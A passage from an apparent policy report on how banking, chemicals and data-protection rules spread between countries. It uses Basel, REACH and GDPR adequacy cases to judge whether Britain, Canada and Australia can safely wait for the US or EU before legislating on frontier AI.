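In Simmons's framework, smaller countries react to the dominant centre. *The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins, 2004) later found that they react at least as much to each other. The study followed up to 182 members of the International Monetary Fund from 1967 to 1996 and recorded when each lifted or reimposed restrictions on capital movements, payments for trade, and exchange rates. It then estimated how the chance of a change in a given year depended on what other countries had done.

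The study grouped countries by credit rating to identify rivals for foreign capital, on the theory that an investor who has set aside money for risky bonds will choose among similarly risky countries. When the share of a country's rivals with open capital accounts rose by ten percentage points, the country became about 1.8 times as likely to open its own. Countries were also more likely to impose restrictions when their rivals had them. Trade with the United States, investment treaties with it and the party of its president had no significant effect, and borrowing from the IMF did not make countries more likely to liberalise. Governments also tended to follow countries with the same dominant religion, which the study interprets as a search for models among cultural peers.

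Countries with the same credit rating are alike in many other ways, so they may have adopted similar policies partly because they faced similar problems. A second measure of rivalry, based on education and infrastructure, gave results in the same direction, but they were statistically significant only for the opening of capital accounts. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that middle powers will act once Washington does. If AI policy spreads in the same way, Canada's decision will depend more on Britain and Australia than on Congress, and a law in any one of the three countries would make it easier for the other two to legislate.

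### Why countries copy Basel, and how much of it

Counting the countries that "follow Basel" greatly overstates how much of it they have adopted. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) splits Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and uses survey answers to see which of them 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee had adopted by 2015. For Basel II, 71 had adopted at least one component, but the average was 3.5 out of ten. For Basel III, 41 had adopted at least one, and the average was 1.3 out of eight. Only 19 let banks use their own models to measure risk. Adoption also varied widely between countries. In 2008, Colombia had six of the ten Basel II components and Madagascar had one. Regulators reported these figures themselves, and those who had adopted something were probably more likely to answer, so the true averages may be lower.

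The 2017 paper also tested why some countries adopted more. Countries with at least one domestic bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II by 2008, and 0.76 more of Basel III by 2015, than otherwise similar countries. Under Basel's rules, a host country should check whether a visiting bank's home supervision is adequate. If it isn't, the bank may have to set up a separately funded local company, which costs more than opening a branch. A government that adopts the standard therefore helps its own banks expand. Countries with large financial sectors also adopted more. How much capital banks already held made no difference, which suggests that the cost of holding more was not what deterred most countries.

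Jones and Zeitz attribute much of the shallow adoption to complexity, since the rules require skilled supervisors, credit ratings and legal powers that many poorer states lack. Their statistical evidence is mixed. Countries with generally better regulatory institutions adopted more of Basel II, but the number of supervisors per bank had no detectable effect, perhaps because countries count supervisors differently. The sample was too small to test all the explanations together, so Jones and Zeitz mostly tested each one separately.

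Some regulators adopt rules that don't suit them. Politicians and regulators in developing countries use Basel standards to signal to foreign investors and international institutions, according to a brief based on the same research and published by the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network. Australia, Britain and Canada have plenty of capable bank supervisors, but few governments have many people who can evaluate a frontier AI model. A middle power that copied an American or European AI law for its reputation could likewise end up with a law its officials can't fully apply.

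### Whether banks move to lighter rules

Evidence from banking gives some support to ministers who fear that AI companies will leave. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) measured the yearly growth in loans, bonds and other claims that banks from 26 countries held on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared this growth with surveys of bank regulation in the home and destination countries, allowing for distance, language, income, legal institutions and any fixed features of each country. Claims grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Growth was 1.05 percentage points faster when the home country's capital rules were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between countries, and 0.77 points slower when the destination's rules were stricter by the same amount.

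These are noticeable effects, but other factors mattered more. Total inflows grew 2.6 points faster to the destination with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do than to the one with the most. A one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights added about 6 points. Light rules also had a much stronger effect in developed countries with secure property rights. Lax rules alone don't attract much money, but a rich country with reliable courts may gain from relaxing its rules. The British, Canadian and Australian governments are therefore among those with the most reason to take the competitive argument seriously.

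Cause and effect are hard to separate here because governments also change their rules in response to capital flows. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by using only the variation in regulation that they could predict from other facts, including a country's latitude, its ethnic divisions and how long it had been independent, and their results held. But this method works only if those facts affect lending solely through regulation, once the other controls are in place, and it is hard to believe that latitude does.

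Banks may also take more risk abroad when rules tighten at home. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly had laxer lending standards abroad. Higher minimum capital at home had the same effect to a lesser degree, and the pattern was stronger where home supervision was less efficient. Popov (2012), in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, warned that curbing risk in one market may push it into another. This is a risk for a country that waits to see what a larger jurisdiction does. If an American AI law restricted only what companies could release to Americans, developers might try out riskier products in countries that had not yet legislated. A law that regulated how developers train and test their products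 would leave less room for that.

Bank takeovers follow a similar pattern, though it may be less worrying. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) studied 916 cross-border deals announced between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the countries of the banks they bought. Karolyi later wrote that not all regulatory arbitrage is cause for concern. A buyer from a strict country may be escaping its rules, but it may also bring better risk management to the bank it buys.

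### The postponements of 2025

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed the last part of its response to the financial crisis, which regulators call Basel 3.1 in Britain and the "Basel endgame" in the United States. One of its main aims was to stop banks from using their own models to shrink their capital requirements too far. If a bank's risk-weighted assets were 100 under the standard formula but 60 under its own models, an 8% requirement would mean holding 4.8 of capital instead of 8. The reform sets a floor for the modelled figure at 72.5% of the standard one, so this bank would need 5.8. The package also rewrote the rules on trading in bonds, shares and derivatives.

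Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had planned to apply the package from January 2026. On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, it postponed the start to January 2027, citing uncertainty over the timing of the American rules as well as competitiveness and growth. This is one of the clearest cases of deferral on the public record, because the regulator named the foreign decision it was waiting for. It also had a domestic motive, since ministers had written to the main regulators a few weeks earlier asking for ideas to raise economic growth.

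Canada had moved faster than most countries. It adopted the bulk of the package in 2023 and was raising its floor in steps, from 65% to 67.5% and eventually to 72.5%. In July 2024 its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, delayed the next step by a year. On 12 February 2025 it stopped the increases until further notice, citing uncertainty about when other countries would apply the reforms. It promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming them. The bank in the example above would hold 5.4 of capital under Canada's 67.5% floor, 0.4 less than under the full standard.

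| | Position in January 2025 | What it did next | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2023 proposal to raise large banks' requirements had stalled | Proposed a replacement in March 2026 that would lower them slightly overall | Delayed and diluted |
| EU | Most of the package in force, with long transitional concessions; trading rules due in 2026 | Postponed the trading rules to January 2027 | Mostly kept, one part delayed |
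| Britain | Start planned for January 2026 | Moved the start to January 2027, and to January 2028 for banks' own models of trading risk | Delayed but largely kept |
| Canada | Floor at 67.5%, due to reach 72.5% in 2027 | Held the floor at 67.5% with no end date | Mostly kept, last steps suspended |

The largest retreat was in the United States. Regulators there first proposed raising the core capital that large banks must hold by about 16%. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a much smaller increase, which the regulators never formally proposed. His successor, Michelle Bowman, started again. This fits Simmons's assumption that the dominant centre follows its own domestic politics, but it left the United States without settled rules, and her framework barely covers countries waiting for a rule that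 doesn't arrive.

Britain published its final rules in January 2026, before the American agencies had issued even their new proposal, so it had learned very little about the American rules from a year's delay. It kept waiting only on the part of the trading rules that covers banks' own models. Trading was also the part that the EU put off. Competition is fiercest in trading because a large bank can often record a trade in London, Paris or New York, whereas a mortgage on a house in Leeds is hard to move. Regulators therefore deferred longest on the business that is easiest to move abroad, as the competition channel would predict, and went ahead with much of the rest.

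Some countries did not wait. Switzerland applied the package on 1 January 2025, and Australia had introduced the full 72.5% floor two years earlier. Australia is also one of the main cases of deferral on AI, so a country that moves early in one field can still defer in another.

The delay to Basel 3.1 probably did Britain little harm. The regulator estimated that the package would raise the main capital requirement of major British banks by less than 1% on average, and the banks still had to obey the existing rules in the meantime. In the previous section's waiting calculation, the harm prevented by a year of the new law would therefore be small. Throughout the delay, Britain also had a full text of the new rules and a starting date. Banking is a poor precedent for a British minister who wants to wait on AI, because the banking delay only postponed changes to existing rules, and Britain has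 no AI law to rely on while it waits.

### Which case frontier AI resembles

For a country that imports its frontier models, AI safety legislation is closest to Simmons's fourth case, sharing information about fraud. Other regulators gain little by copying the dominant centre, and the centre suffers little harm if they don't.

Middle powers gain little from copying because the mechanism that spread capital rules is largely missing. A Korean or Canadian bank that wants to lend in New York benefits if its home regulator is well regarded. Most middle powers have no frontier AI developer, so a strict law at home doesn't improve any local developer's reputation or help it enter foreign markets. France and Canada, with Mistral and Cohere, are partial exceptions, and they would have more reason to copy if buyers abroad began to ask which country had supervised a model. At present, customers can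 judge a model by its developer's record and published tests, so the law in the developer's home country matters little to them.

Lax AI rules elsewhere do little harm to the dominant centre because most of the models come from there. If Congress required safety tests before release, the requirement could bind American developers whether or not Britain had the same law. Lax British rules would expose people in Britain first. The American government would then have little reason to press Britain to legislate. In September 2026 it was instead restricting British testing of American companies' models.

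For this case Simmons's framework predicts little harmonisation and a minimal role for international bodies. Securities regulators cooperated more than that through bilateral deals, and governments have begun to do the same on AI. In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum on testing models together. Like the securities agreements, it has no legal force.

The classification depends on where developers can work. If a strict American law led a developer to move its training to a country without one, or if companies there published the weights of dangerous models, the harm would reach Americans. The host country would profit from its lax rules, and would profit more as other countries tightened theirs. This is the money-laundering case, in which Simmons expects the dominant centre to apply pressure, an international body to monitor countries, and rules to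 converge slowly and incompletely. A middle power with cheap electricity and large data centres could come under that pressure.

The resemblance to fraud cases also weakens the most reassuring argument for deferral, that middle powers will legislate once a larger jurisdiction has set the standard. Many banking regulators did follow, but because their banks would have suffered otherwise. A government that imports its AI models would face no such penalty if it kept waiting after Congress had acted.

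## What chemicals rules show

Several countries have copied the EU's chemicals law, even though no foreign regulator penalises companies from countries that haven't. Chemical companies that sell in Europe already have to produce safety data for the EU, so other governments can ask for the same data at much lower cost. If AI worked the same way, a middle power that waited for the EU could introduce its own law more cheaply.

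The EU's REACH law (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) entered into force in June 2007. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards and uses. Larger volumes require more data. Earlier EU law had required tests mainly for new substances and left most older ones unexamined. REACH gave companies until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register the older ones, with the earliest deadlines for the largest volumes and the most hazardous substances.

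Britain's environment department, Defra, kept this design after Brexit. Its *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) explains that registration is not approval. A company can sell a substance once it has registered it, and regulators later use the data to decide whether to restrict the substance or require permission for its use. The closest equivalent in AI would require companies to submit test results before selling a model, but not to wait for a licence.

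### Why exporters hold EU-grade data

Suppose a South Korean company sells 500 tonnes of a solvent a year in the EU. Its importer, or a representative it appoints there, has to register the solvent. Companies that register the same substance submit much of the data jointly, so the Korean company either pays for part of the testing or buys access to studies that others own. The studies test, for example, whether the solvent causes cancer or kills fish, and the results don't depend on where the buyer lives.

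If South Korea then requires the same studies the exporter already did for the EU, the exporter pays for little more than the paperwork, while a domestic rival that never sold in Europe has to pay for the data as well. If the data costs 50 and the paperwork 5, the exporter pays 5 and the rival 55. If the Korean government designed different tests, the exporter might have to pay for a second set of data. The exporter may still prefer no Korean law, but once a law looks likely, it has good reason to lobby for a copy of the EU's. The government also saves work by adopting the EU's forms and data requirements.

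All this assumes that the exporter has the right to reuse the data. A company that paid for access to the studies may be allowed to cite them only in an EU registration, a limitation that later proved expensive for British companies.

### Vogel's argument

In *Trading Up* (1995), published twelve years before REACH, the American political scientist David Vogel described how trade can raise standards. He was answering environmental campaigners who expected free trade to lower them. He called the downward pressure the Delaware effect, after the state whose permissive company law attracts corporate registrations. He called the upward pressure the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which carmakers had to meet to sell in its large market and which other states later adopted. Bradford extended this idea into the Brussels effect.

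Vogel and Kagan qualify the claim in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, writing that economic integration can strengthen standards "under certain circumstances". The strict jurisdiction must be a market that exporters depend on. The rule must also apply to the product itself, since a country can more easily turn away a dangerous toy at the border than a safe toy made in a polluting factory.

Some domestic companies must gain from the stricter rule too. Vogel illustrated this with the American image of "baptists" and "bootleggers", in which Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers profit from it. According to *Of green and greenbacks*, Down To Earth's review of the book, he argued that American anti-smoking groups had little success against cigarette exports because they had moral support but no domestic industry stood to gain. International institutions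 also help, and the review credits the EU with spreading the standards of Europe's greener countries to the rest of the continent.

### Japan, South Korea and Turkey

REACH met most of Vogel's conditions, and countries with large chemical industries responded to it.

| | Japan | South Korea | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | Amendment of 2009 to a law of 1973 | K-REACH, in force from January 2015 | KKDIK, published in June 2017 |
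| Time after REACH took effect | About 2 years | 7½ years | 10 years |
| What it copied | Attention to chemicals already on the market | Registration with safety data, and joint submission | Nearly the whole system |
| What it softened | Companies report volumes and uses, and the government chooses what to assess | Only 510 existing substances had to be registered at first | Temporary registration before the full dossier |
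| Deadlines for existing substances | No general registration deadline | July 2018 for the first 510, later ones in stages | End of 2023, then end of 2026, 2028 and 2030 |

Japan was the first to act and copied the least from REACH. It had evaluated every new chemical before sale since 1973 but had assessed only some of those already on the market, according to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2009). An amendment then required companies to report existing chemicals too, above a set quantity. A summary of the amendment from Japan's Ministry of the Environment cites REACH as part of the background, alongside public concern and an international goal of minimising harm from chemicals by 2020. But the government kept most of the work of assessing existing chemicals, whereas REACH had moved much of that work to companies.

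South Korea replaced part of its older toxic chemicals law with K-REACH, according to a presentation by Lee. K-REACH first required registration for 510 priority substances, then for other existing chemicals. For the latter group, Labcorp, a testing company, lists a pre-notification deadline of June 2019 and registration dates that depend on tonnage.

South Korea's rule for new chemicals was originally stricter than the EU's, requiring registration from 0.1 tonnes a year. CIRS Group's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations, Easing Notification Requirements for New Chemical Substances* describes a February 2024 revision that raised the threshold to one tonne. ChemRadar explains that companies below the threshold now only have to notify the government, but must treat a new substance as hazardous until its hazards are known. The revision weakened the Korean rule to bring it into line with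 the EU's, so it was not the start of a race to the bottom. Enviliance's *South Korea Promulgates Latest Revision of K-REACH* reports new rules from November 2025 on how companies split the cost of joint registration, which had caused disputes among them.

Turkey had required companies to report existing chemicals since 2008, with the same one-tonne threshold as REACH, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Ripples of REACH*. It published its full version of REACH on 23 June 2017, according to the testing company Bureau Veritas. The original registration deadline was the end of 2023, but the compliance firm APA Engineering reported that the government was considering an extension at the industry's request. Mondaq's *Recent Developments* describes a later amendment that staggered the deadlines by tonnage, with the last at the end of 2030, twelve years after the EU's final deadline.

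According to the National Law Review, companies can file a temporary registration first, and the new deadlines for the full dossiers may be extended by another two years. Turkish ministry notices collected by the consultancy CRAD (2026) set 30 September 2026 as the date for temporary registrations. The notices let companies file individually because they had struggled to agree on who should lead each joint registration.

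In these three cases, the countries that copied the EU's rules more closely took longer to do it. All three had the EU's text from the start, but companies and officials still had to organise the data, which is slow work. Turkey also had a reason to copy that Canada and Australia lack, since as a candidate for EU membership it has to bring its laws into line with the EU's. Because all three countries followed the EU, they don't show how often countries do so. The United States, for example, rewrote its chemicals law in 2016 without adopting REACH's general duty to register chemicals with safety data.

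### Britain's separate regime

Britain was well placed to copy the EU's chemicals law, REACH. When it left the EU's system at the end of 2020, it kept the text almost unchanged, and companies had already registered about 20,000 substances on its market. But the EU kept the registration data, so Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had almost none of the information that made the law useful. Northern Ireland stayed under the EU's version.

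British companies therefore had to register the same substances again, and many would have had to buy access to the data from the industry groups that compiled it for the EU. Defra's *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024) estimated the cost at about £2 billion by 2030, with a range of £1.3 billion to £3.5 billion. The 2026 government response lowered the top of the range to £3.3 billion. A total of £2 billion averages about £100,000 for each of 20,000 substances, though the cost would vary greatly among them.

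Fixed costs like this take a larger share of sales in a smaller market. If data for a substance costs £100,000, that is 1% of sales for a company that sells £10 million, and 5% for one that sells £2 million. The 2024 assessment warned that some companies might stop supplying chemicals in Britain instead of registering them. Ministers who fear losing AI models have a similar worry, but a fixed cost can lead chemical companies to withdraw without any of them first threatening to.

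The government has postponed the UK REACH registration deadlines three times. Defra's *Consultation on Extending the UK REACH Transitional Registration Submission Deadlines* (2025) gives the history up to that year, and *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) put the latest dates into law.

| Year of decision | First deadline | Second deadline | Last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021, for all substances | None | None |
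| 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2031 |

The 2023 postponement gave officials time to design a cheaper system. After taking office in 2024, Labour reconsidered the plan, partly because it wanted closer relations with the EU, and the system was not ready for the 2026 deadline. Each time, ministers could reasonably say that companies shouldn't spend money on requirements that were about to change. They acted like the minister in the earlier waiting calculation who decides one year at a time, and the first deadline is now eight years later than originally planned.

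In its *RPC Opinion* (2026), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's cost estimates, reports a net benefit of £83 million for the latest delay. Most of that comes from companies paying registration costs later. Defra acknowledged that delay could reduce protection for health and the environment but put no price on the loss, so the figure can't show that the delay was worthwhile. The committee also wondered why Britain needed a separate system if HSE could use information from the EU's system.

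In March 2026 the government came close to agreeing. Companies will submit their conclusions about a substance's hazards but will not routinely have to supply the studies behind them, though HSE will be able to ask for more. Britain will also follow the EU's regulatory decisions unless it has "compelling reasons to diverge". A minister told the House of Lords that the new model should cut the £2 billion cost by around 70% (Westminster Brief, 2026), which would leave about £600 million. Defra asked for comments on the legal text by 10 November (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*).

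At a trade show in May, officials described the exceptions as very rare. Baker (2026) says in *UK to prioritise alignment with EU on chemicals regulation* that they are understood to include national security. In a related set of chemicals rules, HSE has decided to recognise only the EU as a trusted jurisdiction.

Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026), a coalition of environmental groups, argues that the delays have prolonged people's exposure to harmful chemicals. It also doubts that HSE could justify a different decision from the EU's without the underlying studies, and points out that requesting them later would bring back the cost the plan is meant to avoid. Defra replied that duties on labelling and workplace safety still apply, and that HSE classifies hazards through a separate process. This reasonably answers the concern about basic protection. The coalition has a stronger case against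 the claim that Britain will keep full control of its decisions, because a regulator that can't afford the studies will usually have to follow the one that has them.

Defra concedes that UK REACH has worked "much more slowly than EU REACH" and that the resulting divergence has harmed the industry. Britain fell behind without choosing to, as the EU kept adding restrictions and new classes of hazard. A middle power's copy of an AI law could diverge from the original in the same way unless the country also pays staff to keep it up to date.

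### Accepting each other's tests

Countries can share safety tests without having the same law. In 1981 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the agreed methods, regulators in the others must accept the results for their own assessments. There are about 150 test guidelines, and countries outside the OECD can join the agreement, according to slides from Concawe, a research body for the oil refining industry.

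The system has two technical parts. Test guidelines specify how to carry out a particular study, such as one on toxicity to fish. Principles of good laboratory practice cover how laboratories plan studies and keep records, and governments inspect laboratories for compliance. A regulator can then rely on a study done abroad instead of repeating it. Each regulator still draws its own conclusions, so two governments can accept the same cancer study even if only one of them bans the substance.

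The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated that the organisation's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The OECD reports that an earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was about €177 million after deducting the cost of taking part. Much of the saving comes from mutual acceptance, but the total also includes savings from other shared work.

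This agreement didn't spare British companies the cost of re-registration, because it requires governments to accept valid studies without requiring the owners to share them for free. A country that wants to reuse foreign tests therefore needs both a regulator willing to accept them and a company with the right to submit them.

### Environmental policy in 24 countries

REACH is one law, and the jurisdictions that followed it may be unusual. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) compared pairs of countries on 40 environmental policies, using data from 24 industrialised countries. The average pair's similarity rose from 3.5% in 1970 to 56.1% in 2000.

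They then tested three explanations. The first was harmonisation, in which countries accept binding obligations through the EU or a treaty. The second was communication, such as when officials exchange ideas through international organisations without any duty to adopt them. The third was regulatory competition, including a race to the bottom. Harmonisation explained most of the convergence, and communication explained a considerable part. Competition did not seem to matter.

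That is good evidence against the fear that trade inevitably weakens rules, since these countries traded heavily with each other for thirty years. Competition may still have stopped a government from adopting a particular rule. Rising incomes and public concern about pollution may also have pushed all 24 countries in the same direction.

The importance of binding obligations is less reassuring for a government that defers AI safety legislation. The countries converged largely because they had agreed to, and an EU member that didn't carry out a directive could be taken to court. Britain, Canada and Australia have no comparable obligation to legislate on frontier models once the United States or the EU has done so. Communication between officials and their foreign counterparts could still have some effect, and it can start before a foreign law passes.

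### How AI models differ from chemicals

Benzene is the same substance in Ulsan and in Leeds, and a sound study of its toxicity from 1995 is still useful. A frontier model is much less stable, because developers update it after release, customers connect it to new tools, and anyone who has its weights can train it further and remove its safeguards. A test result applies to one version in one setting, so before relying on it, a regulator would have to know how much the product on sale differs from the one the developer tested.

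Governments have no agreed set of methods for testing AI like the OECD's for chemicals. Two competent laboratories that follow the same OECD guideline on fish toxicity should get similar results, but teams testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may ask different questions and put different amounts of effort into getting round its safeguards. If one team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may not have tried hard enough.

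REACH also uses tonnage to decide which chemicals need the most data and which to address first. That makes sense when exposure grows with volume. With AI, one user of one copy might cause serious harm, so sales are a poor guide to the worst risks.

Copying slowly also matters more for AI than for chemicals. Many of the chemicals on sale when REACH took effect were still on sale seven and a half years later, when South Korea's version began, but developers replace frontier models within months. A country that followed the EU's AI Act at South Korea's pace would have its own law in early 2032, when the models it was meant for would be long out of date.

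The politics of chemicals rules and AI safety legislation also differ. Chemical exporters in South Korea, Turkey and Japan could gain from EU-style rules at home, whereas in most middle powers campaigners support AI safety legislation but few local companies would profit from it.

AI developers should find it easier to reuse data than British chemical companies did, in one respect. The chemical companies needed studies owned by groups of other companies, whereas an AI developer generally controls its own safety test results and can submit them to a second government without having to buy them.

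## What data protection laws show

When other countries copied the EU's chemicals law, the exporters that already held the data gained most directly. With data protection, the EU also rewards countries that copy its law. If the European Commission judges a country's law equivalent to the EU's, companies can send Europeans' personal data there as freely as between member states. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen both called in 2019 for a "GDPR for AI", modelled on the EU's data protection law.

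### How the laws spread

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* by the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf (2025). He has repeated the count regularly since 2011, when he found 76, according to MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*. His counts for the years in between are in *Global data privacy laws 2021*, *Now 157 Countries* (2022) and *Global data privacy laws 2023*.

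| Date of count | Countries with a data privacy law |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 76 |
| Start of 2019 | 132 |
| Start of 2021 | 145 |
| March 2022 | 157 |
| Early 2023 | 162 |
| March 2025 | 172 |

Adoption of data protection laws has probably slowed. The table implies that about seven countries a year adopted one between 2011 and the start of 2021, though some of those may be older laws that Greenleaf's first survey missed. He calculates an average of 5.4 a year since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since 1973. A slowdown fits the S-shaped curve of policy diffusion, in which adoption slows once few countries remain. By 2023 only 18% of UN members had neither a law nor a bill, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*.

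Most of these laws resemble Europe's, though the exact share depends on how close the resemblance must be. The French data protection regulator's *The European model* cites Greenleaf's 2012 finding that later laws outside Europe were very similar to the EU's 1995 directive, the predecessor of the GDPR. By 2018, about 75 countries outside Europe had EU-style laws, a large majority of the non-European countries with data protection laws. Only about ten of them had adopted principles introduced by the GDPR, but more did so afterwards. Thailand's 2019 law, for example, included the right to move one's data to another service and a duty to report breaches. Greenleaf judged that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of the twelve laws passed in the year to March 2022.

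### The adequacy decision

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. A German employer that wants a company in Seoul to run its payroll would normally have to include standard clauses in the contract and check that Korean law lets the company honour them. An adequacy decision removes these requirements for transfers to an entire country. The Commission proposes the decision, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national regulators) gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states have to approve it before the Commission adopts it, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*.

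The foreign law must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical. The Commission also considers whether the country has an independent regulator, whether Europeans can complain, and how much access police and intelligence agencies have to the data. Approval doesn't exempt anyone from the GDPR. Armingaud, Chung and Nietsch note in *A New Framework for Transfers of Personal Data* that a Korean company selling directly to Europeans still has to follow the GDPR when it collects their data.

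| Country | What it changed or promised | Approval | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | An independent regulator, extra rules for data from the EU, assurances on state access and a complaints system | January 2019 | Mutual recognition, days before a trade agreement took effect |
| South Korea | A stronger regulator and additional safeguards | December 2021 | Free transfers to companies and public bodies, except for some credit data |
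| United Kingdom | Little, because it kept the GDPR after Brexit | June 2021, renewed in December 2025 | Continued free transfers, until December 2031 unless extended |
| Brazil | A law of 2018 modelled closely on the GDPR | January 2026 | Mutual recognition, as part of a wider trade partnership |

Japan reformed its 2003 privacy law in 2015, with effect from May 2017. The European Commission needed further protections before it would approve data transfers to Japan, so in June 2018 the Japanese regulator adopted Supplementary Rules covering matters such as sensitive data and onward transfers to other countries. WiredGov's *EC adopts adequacy decision on Japan* (2019) says that these rules bind Japanese companies and that the regulator and courts can enforce them. But the rules' title, as given in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), limits them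 to personal data transferred from the EU. Japan had gained the Commission's approval partly by protecting Europeans' data better than its own citizens' data. It amended its general law in 2020 and 2021, and the European Commission (2023) found that the two systems had converged further.

South Korea provides the clearest evidence that the reward changed a country's general law. A government task force began preparing in 2015. After two rounds of negotiation ended without approval, the National Assembly amended the country's main privacy laws in January 2020. According to EU Monitor, the most important change for the Commission was the independent regulator's stronger powers to investigate and enforce. The government also had domestic reasons for the reform, which cleared up overlaps between Korean regulators and let companies make more use of data stripped of direct identifiers. Talks concluded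 in March 2021, and Reynders and Yoon (2021) announced the final decision in a joint statement that December.

Britain defers to the EU on data protection mostly by limiting how far it changes its own law. When Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, the European Commission's approval for personal data to flow to Britain was about to expire, and the Commission extended it by six months so that it could examine the new law first. It then renewed the approval for six years, with a review after four, according to the Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) called the outcome expected. A British minister who wants to loosen data protection much further will have to consider whether the Commission would renew the approval again when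 it expires in 2031.

The formal procedure for Brazil's EU adequacy decision took less than five months. The Commission began it on 5 September 2025 and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*. Kanstinger (2026) notes in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* that the European Data Protection Board had highlighted how closely Brazil's law followed the GDPR.

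A country can lose its approval if the Commission withdraws it, it expires, or the EU's Court of Justice strikes it down. The United States lost its arrangement in court twice, in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court ruled this way both times because of the powers of American intelligence agencies, which no privacy regulator or company could change. The Commission approved a third American arrangement in July 2023. *GDPR and international trade*, by Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, explains that adequacy decisions used to be brief and mainly about commercial privacy, but became much more demanding after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance.

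### Most countries copied without the reward

Adequacy decisions are rare. There were 16 before Brazil's, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. One is for the European Patent Organisation, and the American one covers only companies that sign up to it. That leaves about 15 of the roughly 140 countries and territories outside the European Economic Area with general data privacy laws, or about one in ten. Hope of approval may still have influenced others.

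The EU has never granted Australia an adequacy decision, partly because Australian privacy law has long exempted most small businesses. Australian companies can still receive European data if they sign standard contractual clauses. This takes money and lawyers' time, but it is a much milder penalty than exclusion from the market.

No country in Southeast Asia has an adequacy decision either, so the region can help show what else led governments to copy. *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024) compares internal and external causes of the region's GDPR-like provisions, and argues for looking beyond the Brussels effect to how governments learn while making policy. In a master's thesis, Gomes sorted evidence on the region into four mechanisms and found competition and learning more prominent than emulation and socialisation (the gradual adoption of shared norms through contact).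 So market pressure mattered, but governments also seem to have judged parts of the European law useful in themselves.

This kind of research depends heavily on how a scholar reads policy documents, and a government that copies for trade reasons can easily say that it has learned from best practice. The parts of the GDPR that governments left out may be better evidence of their motives. *From fragmentation to interoperability* compared the laws of Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore with the GDPR and found that they adopted its core principles but kept their own priorities. Vietnam's priorities concern state security, an area where the European Commission has become especially demanding, so a government writing mainly to win the Commission's approval would probably not have kept them. I think learning better explains these partial copies, though commercial pressure could still explain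 why the governments started from the European text.

### What American companies promised Americans

People in countries without a similar law might still have benefited from the GDPR if companies had applied it worldwide. Google and Facebook appeared to do this in 2018, when they revised their privacy policies for users everywhere. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter tested how typical these two companies were. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The sample included many of the most visited websites in the United States, with British and German sites for comparison.

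A computer analysis showed that American privacy policies grew by an average of 16.7% between April and July 2018, while those on the European sites grew by 59.6%. The longer policies didn't always give Americans more rights, since some companies added a right to deletion but reserved it for Europeans. In a draft of the study, *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, Frankenreiter describes how Amazon rewrote the policies on its British and German sites that May but left the American one unchanged.

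He therefore also used a sample of 246 policies that researchers had read and scored on nine items the GDPR requires. Seven were rights, such as deletion, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. For each American site, he calculated separate scores for its promises to Europeans and to Americans.

| Policies in October 2018 | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| 96 EU sites | 6.13 |
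| 150 American sites, promises to Europeans | 2.98 |
| The same American sites, promises to Americans | 1.23 |

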